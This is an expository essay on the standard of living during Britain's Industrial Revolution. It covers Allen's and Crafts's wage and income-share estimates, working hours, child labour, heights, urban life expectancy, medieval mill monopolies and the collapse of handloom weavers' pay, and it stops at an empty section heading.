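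Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share of profits rose from about 20% to over 40%. The profit rate rose from near 10% to over 20%. Allen calculates profits as what remains of national income after wages and rents, so any error in the wage or output figures also affects the profit figures. Business records give some independent support. The cotton firms Harley studied earned 9–13% around 1800. Wool firms earned 12–16% in the 1850s on all their capital, about half of which was trade credit. Allen estimates that this meant a return of more than 20% on buildings and machinery.

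### How scarce capital could hold wages down

Allen's explanation starts with faster technical progress. In his model, new methods raise output as if there were more workers. This progress ran at 0.4% a year from 1770 to 1801 and 1.3% a year from 1801 to 1830.

Capital could not easily replace labour. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution at about 0.2 in 1810, so workers and capital had to grow almost in step. Much of the investment went into housing and streets for growing towns. Each new job required some of both, and builders already spent as little on them as they could. Many trades also had only one practical way to do the work. English and Indian weavers used similar looms in the 1760s, even though English wages were much higher.

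If each worker suddenly counts as more than one, the economy is short of capital, just as if a crowd of new workers had arrived. Owners of capital can then charge more for it. The size of the effect is easiest to see in the usual textbook model with two inputs. Suppose that workers start with 70% of income, the elasticity is 0.2, and new technology makes each worker count as 1.1 workers. The result depends on how much capital per worker grows at the same time:

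| Growth of capital per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Profit rate | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +6.5% | −6.5% | +37% | 61% |
| 4.5% | +8.2% | +1.3% | +19% | 66% |
| 10% | +10% | +10% | No change | 70% |

The middle row looks much like Engels' pause. Capital grows at a little under half the rate it needs to, so output per worker rises while the wage hardly moves.

High profits eventually end the shortage. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen assumes that only property owners saved. He estimates that capitalists saved about 20% of their profits and landowners about 14% of their rents. As profits took a larger share of income, investment rose from about 6% of national output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. By about 1850 capital was growing as fast as the workforce, counted in this enlarged way, and wages then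 kept up with output, as in the bottom row.

Parliament and trade unions play no part in Allen's account. If he is right, market incentives spread the gains on their own, but took about forty years to do so. He also argues that wages could not have kept up with output during those years, because the economy needed the savings that came from profits. This conclusion holds in his model, which assumes that workers save nothing and that neither the state nor foreign lenders pay for investment, but it is less certain as a claim about what a different government could have done.

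Allen fitted the model to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, without using income shares from the years in between. It still reproduced the timing of the pause and the doubling of the profit rate, which he counts as independent support. But the low elasticity comes from those same two dates. Allen assumed that labour's share fell from 68% to 58% between them while capital's rose from 10% to 32%, then found the production function that fit. Any reason to doubt the fall in labour's share is therefore also a reason to doubt the elasticity. However, the model worked almost as well when Allen fitted it to Clark's wages, with a milder shift against labour.

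### A smaller gap and slower growth

In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published new annual estimates of British output and its prices. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020), a working paper that became a journal article in 2022, used these estimates to repeat Allen's comparison.

Crafts began by correcting the first row of Allen's comparison. Allen's own sources imply that output per worker rose by 39% from 1780 to 1840, not 46%, and new estimates put the rise at 38%. With Allen's price index, real wages rose by 18%, not 12%. Using the new output estimate, the gap between output growth and wage growth falls from 34 percentage points to 20.

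The levels, with 1770 set at 100, show how little there was to share in the early decades:

| Year | Product wage | Real wage | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1800 | 104.2 | 109.3 | 113.8 |
| 1820 | 112.2 | 111.6 | 115.9 |
| 1830 | 124.3 | 114.3 | 124.7 |
| 1840 | 139.8 | 127.1 | 143.9 |
| 1850 | 165.3 | 148.9 | 154.3 |
| 1860 | 167.1 | 154.7 | 164.1 |

After fifty years of famous inventions, output per worker had grown by only 15.9%, and real wages by 11.6%. Real wages fell clearly behind output per worker in the 1820s and 1830s but had nearly caught up by 1850.

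Growth was slow partly because the new machines were confined to a few industries. Textiles, metals and machine-making together still employed only 13.4% of workers in 1851. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but early engines burned a lot of coal, and in 1830 Britain had only about 165,000 horsepower of steam. Crafts estimates that steam added about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Steam contributed most after 1850, about a century after Watt's patent, when wages were already rising, so it is hard to blame steam power for Engels' pause.

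### Cheap cloth and labour's share

Allen and Crafts disagree most about labour's share of income, which Allen puts at 44.4% in 1860 and Crafts at 60.2%. Both start from 55.8% in 1800 and use the same money wages. Much of the difference comes from the prices they use to adjust those wages.

Labour's share equals the product wage divided by output per worker, so Crafts can carry the 1800 figure forward by multiplying it by the growth of the product wage and dividing by the growth of output per worker. For 1840 this gives:

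55.8% × (139.8 ÷ 104.2) ÷ (143.9 ÷ 113.8) = 59.2%

If the real wage takes the place of the product wage, the result is:

55.8% × (127.1 ÷ 109.3) ÷ (143.9 ÷ 113.8) = 51.3%

Labour's share either rises by three points or falls by more than four, depending on the price index. Allen's figure for 1840 is 49.0%. He had to use the real wage because nobody had yet published the annual index of output prices required for the correct calculation.

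The two indexes diverged because Britain exported goods that machines were making cheaper. Its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840, on a scale where 1880 is 100. Cheap cotton cloth lowered the prices of what Britain produced more than the prices of what its workers bought, because workers spent most of their money on food and rent. Between 1800 and 1840, the product wage rose by 34%, output per worker by 26% and the real wage by 16%. British employers were paying workers a slightly larger share of their output, but some of the benefit of cheaper cloth had gone to customers abroad.

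In Crafts's estimates, the share of national income going to profits grew mostly at the expense of landowners, a redistribution he describes as "between vieux riche and nouveau riche". Profits' share rose from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, while that of rents fell from 21.8% to 8.5%.

The argument about prices does not fully refute Allen's case. Allen also calculated labour's share by dividing the national wage bill by national income, both in current pounds. This calculation needs no price index, and it shows a fall from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, though it relies on older estimates of national income. Relative prices also explain only part of the disagreement about 1860. Using the real wage in Crafts's formula gives about 55% for that year, still some ten points above Allen's figure, so the remaining gap must come from other differences in the data.

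But Allen's later work has moved closer to Crafts's view. In 2019 he estimated incomes from social tables, in which contemporaries listed the number of families in each class and what they earned, and found that labour's share was 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. The evidence now favours the view that labour's share changed little in the first half of the nineteenth century, although real wages lagged behind output for part of that period.

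### The rival series side by side

| Estimate | Real wage, 1780–1840 | Labour share, 1800 | Labour share, 1840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, 2009 | +12% (Feinstein's prices) or +18% (his own) | 55.8% | 49.0% |
| Crafts | +18% | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| Clark | +46.5% | 57.7% | 64.5% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | +35% | 60% | about 65% by 1850 |

Clark concludes that workers gained most from the Industrial Revolution because his estimates show wages growing fast and output growing slowly. He estimates that output per person rose by only 29% between 1760 and 1860, compared with 73% in an older estimate by Crafts. Allen objects that Clark's figure would mean productivity grew only in textiles, although historians have also found growth in iron, canals, shipping and farming. Clark's estimate of national income for 1801 is also well above several calculations made at the time. These are good reasons to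 doubt his output figures, but they cast less doubt on his wage figures. Crafts, however, sees no good reason to prefer either Clark's wage data or those of Humphries and Weisdorf to Feinstein's.

Humphries and Weisdorf set labour's share at 60% in 1800 to match Allen, so only the changes in the share come from their own data. In their series the share falls to its lowest point during early industrialisation and then recovers, which they regard as support for a "more nuanced" version of Engels' pause. They also think workers probably earned their higher yearly incomes by working more days a year. A man who earns 20% more by working 20% more days has a higher income but the same daily pay.

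In all these series, British workers' real wages improved slowly at best in the early nineteenth century. None shows the average real wage lower in 1840 than in 1780, but even Clark's figure amounts to growth of only about 0.6% a year, compared with 1.6% a year in Allen's figures for 1860 to 1900. Allen, Crafts and Clark also all find that land's share of income fell between 1800 and 1860 and that capital's share rose.

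### Many more workers

Britain's population grew by about 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770, and by 1.13% a year over the next fifty years. In earlier centuries, growth that fast would have driven wages down.

When Allen ran his model with no population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared. Wages rose almost in step with output per worker after 1801, and the division of income hardly changed, because the country did not have to house and equip a growing workforce. When he held technical progress to its pre-industrial rate, neither output per worker nor inequality rose. The pause in his model therefore required both fast technical progress and fast population growth. Wages rose after 1860, when capital had caught up, even though the population kept growing at about the same pace.

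In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) treat population as the main influence on wages. They assume that when more people work a fixed amount of land, each additional worker adds less to output, so wages fall. They estimate the size of this effect from the Black Death of 1348, which cut England's population by about a third and raised wages by making workers scarce. They attribute wage changes that population and capital cannot explain to changes in productivity.

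Bouscasse and colleagues allow for land becoming less important in production after 1760, because coal-fired steam engines supplied energy that had previously depended on land. Their estimates imply that a 10% rise in population lowered the real wage by 6 or 7% before 1760 but by only about 4% in 1860, if the return on capital stayed the same. England's population grew by about 10% a decade between 1740 and 1860, from 6 million to almost 20 million. Productivity was growing by only 2% a decade at the start of that period, far too slowly to offset the effect of population growth on wages. After 1810 productivity grew by 5% a decade, and the effect of population growth was weakening.

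Bouscasse and colleagues contrast the explanation that population growth held wages down with the common idea that most of the gains went to capital. Their results show that population growth could have held wages down without a shift of income to capital. They don't rule out such a shift, because the model is not designed to measure income shares. Its measure of labour's importance in production is 0.23 before 1760 and 0.36 in 1860. If those numbers were income shares, they would be well below every estimate of what workers received. Their main wage series is also Clark's, though they get similar productivity estimates with Allen's series and with Humphries and Weisdorf's.

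Crafts and Mills (2022), in *Considering the Counterfactual*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They estimate that England's population could grow by 0.4% a year without lowering real wages before 1760, and by 1.5% a year after that. By Crafts's rough calculation, the population growth that actually occurred would have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820 under pre-1760 conditions. Compared with that, the actual rise of 11.6% since 1770 looks good. On this view, new technology had already helped workers by 1820, because it let Britain support many more of them without a fall in pay.

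Crafts and Mills agree with Bouscasse and colleagues that population growth held wages back, but whether it counts as a separate cause depends on why the population grew. Crafts and Mills attribute much of the growth to shocks from outside the economy, which would let a defender of machinery treat its effect on wages as bad luck. But when Bouscasse and colleagues allow for longer working years, rising incomes account for most of the population growth between 1740 and 1860. In that case, workers' gains themselves led to more people competing for jobs, and the defender could not treat the effect on wages as bad luck.

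### War, harvests and the Corn Laws

An older explanation for the pause is that food was expensive for reasons that had little to do with machines. Bad harvests and the wars with France raised food prices at the start of the nineteenth century. The Corn Laws then kept them high until Parliament repealed the laws in 1846, and cheap American grain brought prices down after 1870. Allen's model reproduces the pause without these events, so he sets them aside and suggests that "perhaps incidental features like the Corn Laws really were just incidental".

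That is a weak argument against this particular explanation. Allen's model has only one good, so food can't become more expensive relative to cloth. The wars and the Corn Laws would have done their damage by raising the price of food relative to manufactures, which is part of what separates Crafts's real wage from his product wage.

The timing fits the wars fairly well as an explanation for slow wage growth, and the Corn Laws less well. Crafts's real wage index was 109.3 in 1790 and 1800 and 109.6 in 1810, so real wages were flat through most of the war years. But they did not recover quickly after peace came in 1815, and the index had reached only 114.3 by 1830. Real wages then rose by 11% in the 1830s, while the Corn Laws were still in force, and by 17% in the 1840s, when the laws were repealed. Repeal may have helped, but railways were also being built and the capital stock was growing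 in that decade.

The Corn Laws were meant to protect landowners' incomes, but rents fell as a share of national income in every decade from 1800 to 1860. The laws may have slowed that decline, and they certainly made bread more expensive, but they are unlikely to have diverted most of the gains from industrialisation to landowners. Wages had been rising for decades before American grain arrived in large quantities, and Allen's model predicts most of the later rise without it.

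It is reasonable to attribute part of the stagnation before 1815 to war and poor harvests, and most of the stagnation in the 1820s to population growth and scarce capital. Nobody has yet put all of these causes into one model with separate prices for food and cloth, so exactly how much each contributed remains uncertain.

### Who disappears into the average

Average pay can rise even when nobody's pay has risen. Suppose a village has nine labourers who earn £30 a year each and one spinner who earns £10. The average is £28. If a machine puts the spinner out of work, the village loses £10 of income a year, but the average pay of those still employed rises to £30, an increase of 7%. A series that covers only the labourers shows no change.

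The same problem affects the evidence on new jobs. Allen's social tables, as Crafts reports them, show the lower middle class growing from 253,000 families in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6% of families to 15.4%. Workers' families made up about 61% at both dates. The economy was creating better-paid work, and Crafts takes this as a sign of new tasks. But the tables count families in each class without tracking individual families over time, so they can't show whether the new jobs went to the sons of former spinners or to people with no connection to spinning.

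Most people worked in trades that the new machines had hardly touched, so the average wage could rise modestly even if workers in one trade gained a lot and those in another were ruined. Crafts finds no lasting fall in labour's share, but still describes the effect of mechanisation on some workers as "devastating". His main example is the handloom weavers, whose weekly pay fell by almost three-quarters between 1805 and 1830, while the average real wage rose slightly.

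## Health, working hours and child labour in industrialising Britain

Wage series show what workers could buy, but not how many hours they worked, whether they were children or adults, or how long they were likely to live. A labourer who moved from a Surrey village to Manchester for higher pay might have lost more through illness than he gained in wages.

Historians fill these gaps with other measures. Yearly working hours show how much free time people gave up for their income. Life expectancy at birth is the average age that babies would reach if the death rates of their birth year never changed, so it depends heavily on how many small children die. Adult height mostly reflects childhood conditions, because children grow on the food energy left after keeping warm, working and fighting infection.

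### The working year

Suppose a man earns £20 a year for 2,500 hours of work, or 1.92 pence an hour. His yearly earnings then rise by 15% to £23, and his hours rise by 20% to 3,000. He now earns 1.84 pence an hour, about 4% less than before.

Voth (2001), in *The Longest Years*, used criminal court records to estimate how much working hours rose. Witnesses at the Old Bailey in London and at the northern assizes usually said what they had been doing when they saw a crime. If people sleep eight hours a day, and 45% of witnesses were at work during the other sixteen, people worked an average of 7.2 hours a day, including Sundays and holidays. Voth gave extra weight to times of day with few reports.

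| Year | Hours worked per man | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 2,576 | 686 |
| 1800 | 3,328 | 817 |
| 1830 | 3,356 | 194 |

The 1830 figure averages more than 64 hours a week over the whole year. In London the working day hardly changed in length, but men worked more days, giving up religious holidays and "St Monday", the custom of taking Mondays off. Some historians find that St Monday survived around Birmingham until after 1850.

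The samples are small, with only 28 northern witnesses in 1830. Voth estimates that working hours rose by between 4% and 55% from 1760 to 1830, and considers 23% most likely, although the central estimates in the table imply 30%. In Crafts's series, real wages rose by 14.3% between 1770 and 1830. If that series measures yearly earnings, and hours rose by 23% over roughly the same period, hourly pay fell by 7%. It would have risen by 10% if hours rose by 4%, and fallen by 26% if they rose by 55%.

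Voth makes a similar adjustment to consumption per person, which grew by 0.38% a year, or about 30% over the period. Subtracting the value of the lost leisure reduces this growth to 0.04% or 0.05% a year, about 3% in total. This probably overstates the loss, because it values every lost hour at the hourly wage, even though some men who were idle in 1760 would have been glad of the work.

Machines probably don't explain most of the extra hours. Hours rose about as much in London, which had few mills, as in the North. Voth finds that between the mid-eighteenth century and 1800, hours rose in farming, trade and services but fell in manufacturing, though his mid-century figure for farming comes from just 19 witnesses. Humphries and Weisdorf also conclude that English economic growth began more than two centuries earlier than usually thought, and that people working harder drove it.

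The working year later became shorter. Voth cites an estimate of 3,185 hours for 1856, and the economic historian Mark Koyama cites an estimate of 2,755 hours for 1870 in *Koyama on Working Conditions During the Industrial Revolution*.

### Factory discipline and child workers

Unlike a woman spinning at home, Robert Collyer could not stop work when he was tired. He worked in a Yorkshire mill from the age of eight to fourteen. In a memoir quoted in *The expendables* (Gowland, Caffell and colleagues, 2023), he recalled that a bell rang to start the children's work at six in the morning and to end it at eight in the evening, with one hour for dinner. An overlooker hit them with a leather strap if he caught them sitting down. Collyer wrote that the long hours left the weaker children with crooked limbs.

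Collyer's parents had come to the area as pauper apprentices. Early mills needed fast-flowing water and often stood where few people lived, so their owners took children, some only seven years old, from city workhouses. A contract usually bound them until they were 21. Surviving records show parishes in London and Hull sending at least 79 children to West House, a mill near the village of Fewston, between 1803 and 1814. The Fewston burial register lists 29 deaths of people under 18 at the mill's address between 1805 and 1824.

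Gowland and colleagues studied 154 skeletons from the churchyard, an unusually large number of whom were aged between eight and twenty. Chemical traces in the teeth showed that most of these children had grown up elsewhere. They had eaten little animal protein, were very small for their age and showed signs of lung disease. Their poor growth may have begun in the workhouse. Children who died young were also probably sicker than those who survived. The lung disease is easier to link to the mill, because cotton and flax dust damages the lungs.

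Most working children were not pauper apprentices. Humphries (2010) studied more than 600 autobiographies by working men and found an upsurge in child labour between 1790 and 1850. She links it partly to machinery and the division of labour, but also to the many families that had lost a father or had a lot of children to feed. Humphries (2012), in *Childhood and child labour in the British industrial revolution*, adds that children's work became entrenched in traditional trades and spread through the new factories. In the cotton industry, 43% of workers were under 18 in 1845, and Gowland and colleagues report that the share was substantially higher in some other industries.

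The ages at which children started work are less certain. The history website Brewminate gives averages of about ten and a half in the countryside and eleven and a half in towns, with the youngest starters in industrial districts. Historians disagree about how common work was before the age of ten. On one view, it was never widespread and mainly involved orphans, children of lone parents and children in parish care. The autobiographies can't fully settle the question because men wrote all of them, which Times Higher Education's review *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution* describes as regrettable. The review also says that census returns seriously undercount children's work.

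Families often needed their children's wages. In an article for VoxEU, Humphries reports that inspectors and employers enforcing the age limits turned away or expelled under-age children quite often. Some were upset that they could no longer help their families, while others felt the law had saved them from physical collapse. Jam, biscuits and even bread motivated children to work, but new clothes seldom did. Cheap cotton, the main product of the new machines, was therefore probably not much of a reward for the children who helped to make it.

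### Did people get shorter?

Most British height records from before the twentieth century come from army recruits and prisoners, whose average height historians calculate by year of birth. *Nutritional status and physical growth in Britain, 1750–1980* (Floud 2011) finds that average height rose from men born in the mid-eighteenth century to those born in the late 1820s, then fell for those born in the 1830s. *Optimists or pessimists?* (Cinnirella 2008) finds instead that nutrition worsened from 1740 to 1865, except for a partial recovery among men born between 1805 and 1814. The two disagree about most of the early Industrial Revolution but agree that conditions worsened after about 1830.

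Skeletons suggest that English heights began to decline before there were any factories. Galofré-Vilà, Hinde and Guntupalli used thigh bones to estimate heights over a span of two thousand years. According to the University of Oxford, they found that English heights fell after 1650, to 169 cm by the late 1600s, and kept falling until the early 1800s.

A deeper problem is that Britain's army consisted of volunteers. Suppose half the men in a town are 174 cm tall and half are 166 cm, and ten of each join the army. The recruits average 170 cm, like the town. Civilian wages then rise, and employers particularly want the taller men, who tend to be stronger and healthier. Now four tall men and twelve short ones enlist, and the average recruit is 168 cm. The average height in the army records has fallen by 2 cm, although heights in the town have not changed.

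Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, argue that bias in who was measured could explain the apparent fall in height in both Britain and the United States. Records from France, Italy and the Netherlands, where the army measured nearly all young men, show no large and lasting fall. In 21 North American samples covering more than 230,000 people, average height changed by only about 0.2 cm between 1830 and 1890. But France and Italy urbanised more slowly than Britain, which may be why their men did not get shorter. Bodenhorn and colleagues also mention that one attempt to correct American army records for selection still found a fall, although Mroz disputes the method.

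One English source largely avoids the problem. In 1798 and 1799, constables in Dorset listed the men aged 18 to 45 who might have to serve in the militia and recorded their heights. *Height and health in late eighteenth-century England* (Jaadla, Shaw-Taylor and Davenport, 2020) analyses 6,753 of these men. Their average height was just under 169 cm, and the married men, who had mostly finished growing, were about as tall as older army recruits. This suggests that army records were roughly right around 1800, but the Dorset lists can't show a trend because they cover a single date, and they include no large towns.

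Boys' heights later rose between the 1850s and the 1970s, according to training ship records used in *The Growth Pattern of British Children, 1850-1975* (Gao and Schneider, 2019). A study of soldiers born in the 1890s, summarised by the research institute IZA, found that men from the most disease-ridden districts were an inch shorter than men from the healthiest, and that having six siblings instead of one made men half an inch shorter. A fall in heights after 1830 is therefore plausible, since more children were growing up in unhealthy towns, but the army records alone can't prove it.

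### Life expectancy in the towns

National life expectancy was 41 years in 1826 and 40 in 1850, on figures that Maw reports in *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?*. Around 1840 it was 45 in rural Surrey and 37 in London. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, gives figures for the central districts of seven other large towns:

| Town | 1838–44 | 1861–70 | 1891–1900 |
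|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | 36 | 35 | 38 |
| Bradford | 38 | 36 | 44 |
| Bristol | 33 | 36 | 43 |
| Liverpool | 27 | 25 | 30 |
| Manchester | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| Newcastle | 35 | 34 | 42 |
| Sheffield | 35 | 33 | 39 |
| Average | 33 | 33 | 39 |

Some widely quoted figures are even lower, but many of them are misleading. The Peel Web reports that Manchester labourers who died in 1842 were 17 years old on average, compared with 39 in rural Rutland. These are average ages at death, which are low in any town with many young families because small children make up a large share of the deaths. Maw's life expectancies of 25 for Manchester and 26 for Liverpool come from work by the historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney. Davenport points out that the Manchester figure covers only the most urban parts of the town, and the Liverpool figure only the deaths of 1841.

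Szreter and Mooney argue that life expectancy in large towns fell to 29 or 30 in the 1830s and 1840s. Szreter blames town governments in which ratepayers refused to spend money on housing and sanitation. *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world* repeats the broader claim that industrial workers' lives became shorter. Davenport replies that the evidence for a fall between the 1820s and 1830s comes only from Glasgow, and that mortality in the large English towns hardly changed between 1838 and 1870. Calculations using Szreter and Mooney's method also show no dramatic fall.

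Davenport finds that more small children died from the 1830s onwards, but this happened in the countryside too. In the isolated Devon parish of Morchard Bishop, 48 of every 1,000 children who reached their first birthday died before their fifth in 1825–37. The figure for the surrounding districts in 1838–44 was 86. Across eight such areas, mostly rural or small-town, the average rose by about a quarter, from 76 to 96.

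Davenport attributes much of this to a more dangerous form of scarlet fever, but that can be only part of the explanation. Scarlet fever caused 15% of deaths at these ages in the 1860s, its worst decade in the national figures. Even if it had killed nobody before then, its emergence would have raised the death rate by only about 17%. In Manchester its share was 7% in the 1830s and early 1840s.

Towns had been less healthy a century earlier. In London in the middle of the eighteenth century, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies died in their first year, compared with about 235 in Manchester and Liverpool around 1840. But the growth of towns held back national life expectancy. If a tenth of the population moves from places where life expectancy is 45 to places where it is 33, the national average falls by 1.2 years, even if no place becomes less healthy.

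Life expectancy in towns began to rise after 1870 and caught up with that in the countryside in the 1930s. Public health laws, better food and the decline of scarlet fever may all have contributed, and historians still dispute how much each mattered. In the large towns, the early gains went mainly to children over one. In Manchester, deaths between the ages of one and five fell from 242 per 1,000 in the 1860s to 178 in the 1890s, while deaths in the first year rose slightly, from 200 to 211. Diarrhoea, which spreads through dirty water and food, was a major cause of the extra infant deaths in towns. Sewers and clean water had therefore probably done less for babies by 1900 than the rise in life expectancy suggests.

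### Machines, crowding and the decision to move

Machines directly caused some of this harm, including lung disease from mill dust, lost limbs and the exhaustion of children who had to keep up with them. Most of the early deaths in towns had other causes. Liverpool, a port with few mills, had the lowest life expectancy in Davenport's table for 1838–44, and the mill town of Bradford had the highest (though the ranking depends partly on how much countryside each district included). The cholera epidemic of 1849 killed more than five in every thousand people in Liverpool, Hull, Leeds and Wolverhampton, but was mild in most textile towns. Deaths of young children also rose in Stockholm in the 1840s, although its economy and population had hardly grown in decades.

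Still, many people moved to Manchester because of the mills, so machines contributed to its crowding. The historian Robert Woods thought that higher mortality was unavoidable as towns grew, because diseases such as measles spread more easily in large populations. If Szreter is right about the ratepayers, some of the deaths were avoidable, because a town could have built better drains and kept its mills.

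Optimists reply that most adults moved to the towns by choice, and that staying where they were was often worse. Maw reports that after about 1770 farm wages in the industrialising North rose well above those in the South, which stagnated. Crafts calculates that under the old economy population growth could have cut real wages by a quarter by 1820, which also suggests that the alternative was bleak. Some workers saw the change as a liberation, and Griffin (2013), in *The Industrial Revolution*, uses their autobiographies to describe an age of opportunity, but accepts that children suffered.

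The argument that people chose to move to towns is reasonable for a young man who left a Dorset farm for higher wages. It is weaker for a family whose village had just lost its spinning work, because their move shows only that the town looked better than a village without work. It hardly applies to the Irish who reached Liverpool in 1846 and 1847, driven out by famine and many desperately ill. Pauper apprentices also had little say in where they went, and parents decided for children under five, who were most at risk from town life.

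## Histories of mills, handlooms and the cotton gin

Some machines have greatly raised output while the people who worked with them gained little or nothing. In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2022) count medieval mills, early British textile machines and the American cotton gin among them. Critics reply that lords and slaveholders used the law to make people pay or work, so mills and the gin are poor evidence about free markets. This objection is weakest for the textile machines, because British textile workers were legally free to leave their trade.

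### Medieval mills

Without a mill, someone in the household, usually a woman, spent hours a day grinding grain between two small stones. Domesday Book, the royal survey of 1086, lists about 6,000 watermills in England, and windmills followed a century later.

Lords of manors owned many medieval English mills. Winter (2026), in *Economics, politics, and custom at the country mill*, cites the historian John Langdon's estimate that manorial mills made up 40% of English milling south of the Humber in the fourteenth century, and more in the north. The rest were town mills, mills that tenants had come to hold by inheritance, and household hand or horse mills.

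Under a custom called suit of mill, the people of a manor often had to take all the grain they used at home to the manorial mill, where the miller kept part of it as a toll. They could go elsewhere only if the mill was out of repair or too busy to serve them within a day or two.

Peasants could gain from a mill even while the lord took much of the benefit through his monopoly. Suppose a family eats forty bushels a year and the toll is one bushel in twenty. The family gives up two bushels and avoids the work of grinding, which may be a good bargain. If a rival mill would charge one bushel in forty, the family loses one bushel a year to the monopoly.

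Lords enforced the custom in their own courts. Mills Archive's *Medieval mills and milling* reports that St Albans Abbey confiscated four handmills at a single sitting in the thirteenth century. In 1290 the manor of Chalgrave in Bedfordshire fined Richard of Sharnbrook sixpence and Alice, daughter of William Brid, threepence for not using the lord's mill. Some tenants chose to pay a fine, in effect a licence fee, and grind where they liked.

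A lord could also keep rivals from building mills. Around 1190 a dean named Herbert built a windmill at Bury St Edmunds, where the abbot had his own mills. The monk Jocelin of Brakelond described the quarrel in a chronicle that Fordham University has put online. Herbert said that he would grind only his own corn, and that nobody had the right to deny a man the profit of the wind. Abbot Samson answered that the townspeople would use the new mill and that he could not lawfully stop them because they were free men, so he swore to eat no bread until it came down. Herbert had his own servants demolish it before the abbot's men arrived.

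Later records from Bovey Tracey in Devon show that the lord let the mills to a miller for about £40 a year in the 1590s, and that the rent had risen to £150 by the 1680s. His own yearly payment to the Crown stayed below £5. Winter finds that would-be millers bid against each other for the lease, so the monopoly's profits went to the lord. In the 1690s the lord bought a rival mill nearby, demolished it and added a clause to the estate's lease that banned rebuilding it.

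Historians disagree about how heavily suit of mill, the duty to use the lord's mill, weighed on peasants. Marc Bloch and Pierre Dockès saw it as plain exploitation. Richard Holt argued that it bound only unfree tenants, those legally tied to a lord. Langdon found that it bound free tenants too, though lords enforced it unevenly. Many people evidently ignored it. UK Flour Millers' *Milling through the ages* describes pieces of hand millstones found across Wharram Percy, a Yorkshire village with two manorial mills. The same trade body cites a rough estimate by Langdon and John Ambler that households still ground 20% of all grain. At Bovey Tracey, millers put their losses to rival mills at between £2 10s and £13 6s 8d a year, well below the rent they paid. This suggests that many customers would have come without compulsion, although lords still enforced the custom there to some extent.

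Evidence on peasant incomes is much weaker. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that better mills, ploughs and crop rotation brought peasants almost no benefit, but no series of peasant incomes goes back to the spread of watermills. The nearest substitute is the pay of building labourers, which Bouscasse and colleagues trace from 1250. The labourers' pay fell while the population grew before 1300, rose substantially as plague halved the population by 1450, and fell again as the population recovered. By 1630 both pay and population were almost exactly the same as in 1300. Bouscasse and colleagues infer that productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1590.

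If they are right, lords had no large new gain to seize in those centuries. But the series starts too late to cover the period when most of the watermills were built. Builders' pay is also a poor guide to the incomes of the many peasants who lived mainly from their own land. Mill-building also provided some good jobs. Langdon (1996), in *The Mobilization of Labour in the Milling Industry*, finds that pay and the chances of work seem to have been attractive for craftsmen during much of the thirteenth century.

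Coercion therefore explains well how lords kept their tolls, but it explains less well why ordinary people stayed poor, because wages rose and fell with the population.

### The weavers' boom and collapse

In the 1780s and 1790s British mills produced cheap cotton yarn faster than weavers could weave it, and there was no practical weaving machine. Merchants competed for handloom weavers, who by some accounts earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so thousands of people took it up, including former spinners. Acemoglu and Johnson collect the following estimates, mostly from parliamentary inquiries and the statistician George Wood. There were twelve pence (d) to the shilling (s).

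| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Weaver's weekly pay | Factory worker's weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | 20s 0d | 10s 1d |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 2,400 | – | – |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 8s 3d | 10s 4d |
| 1830 | 240,000 | – | 6s 3d | – |
| 1833–34 | 250,000 | at least 100,000 | – | – |

The pay figures are averages, and earnings varied widely because merchants paid by the piece. A parliamentary committee of 1835 measured the fall in pay by calculating how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver could buy by spending a whole week's pay on one of them. The average fell from 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25. By the 1830s weavers were reportedly working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. They had a motive to exaggerate, because they were asking Parliament for help, but the Hammonds found that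 people with no sympathy for the weavers reported the same conditions.

The power loom cannot explain the whole collapse in handloom weavers' pay, because much of it came before power looms were common. Pay fell by 59% between 1806 and 1820, while the number of handloom weavers grew by 30%. In 1820 there were still seventeen handloom weavers for every power loom, and in the first decade of the century the power loom was hardly faster than a handloom. Weaving was easy to learn, and overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall in pay. Wartime disruption of trade added to it. Acemoglu and Johnson tie the fall to the power loom more closely than these dates support.

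The power loom made a recovery in handloom weaving impossible. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could do the work of up to fifteen handloom weavers. Yet weavers left the trade slowly. MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* shows that handloom weavers outnumbered all cotton factory workers until 1833.

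The historian David Landes thought handloom weavers stayed out of the mills because they were stubborn and would not give up their independence for better pay. Some weavers gave similar reasons. One complained of the power loom's "clattering and noise" and of a discipline no handloom weaver could submit to. At home a weaver chose his own hours and worked alongside his wife and children.

Most handloom weavers had no offer of a place in a mill, though pride can explain why some turned one down. Factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and they preferred women and children, who were paid less and were easier to control. Mill owners also reportedly agreed not to hire workers who had left another employer in the district. Spinning had already mechanised, and no other industry nearby was growing fast enough to absorb so many people.

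As a result, the average pay of all cotton workers, at home and in factories, fell from 16s 8d a week in 1806 to 9s in 1820, while cotton was the country's booming industry.

### The spinners' slower loss

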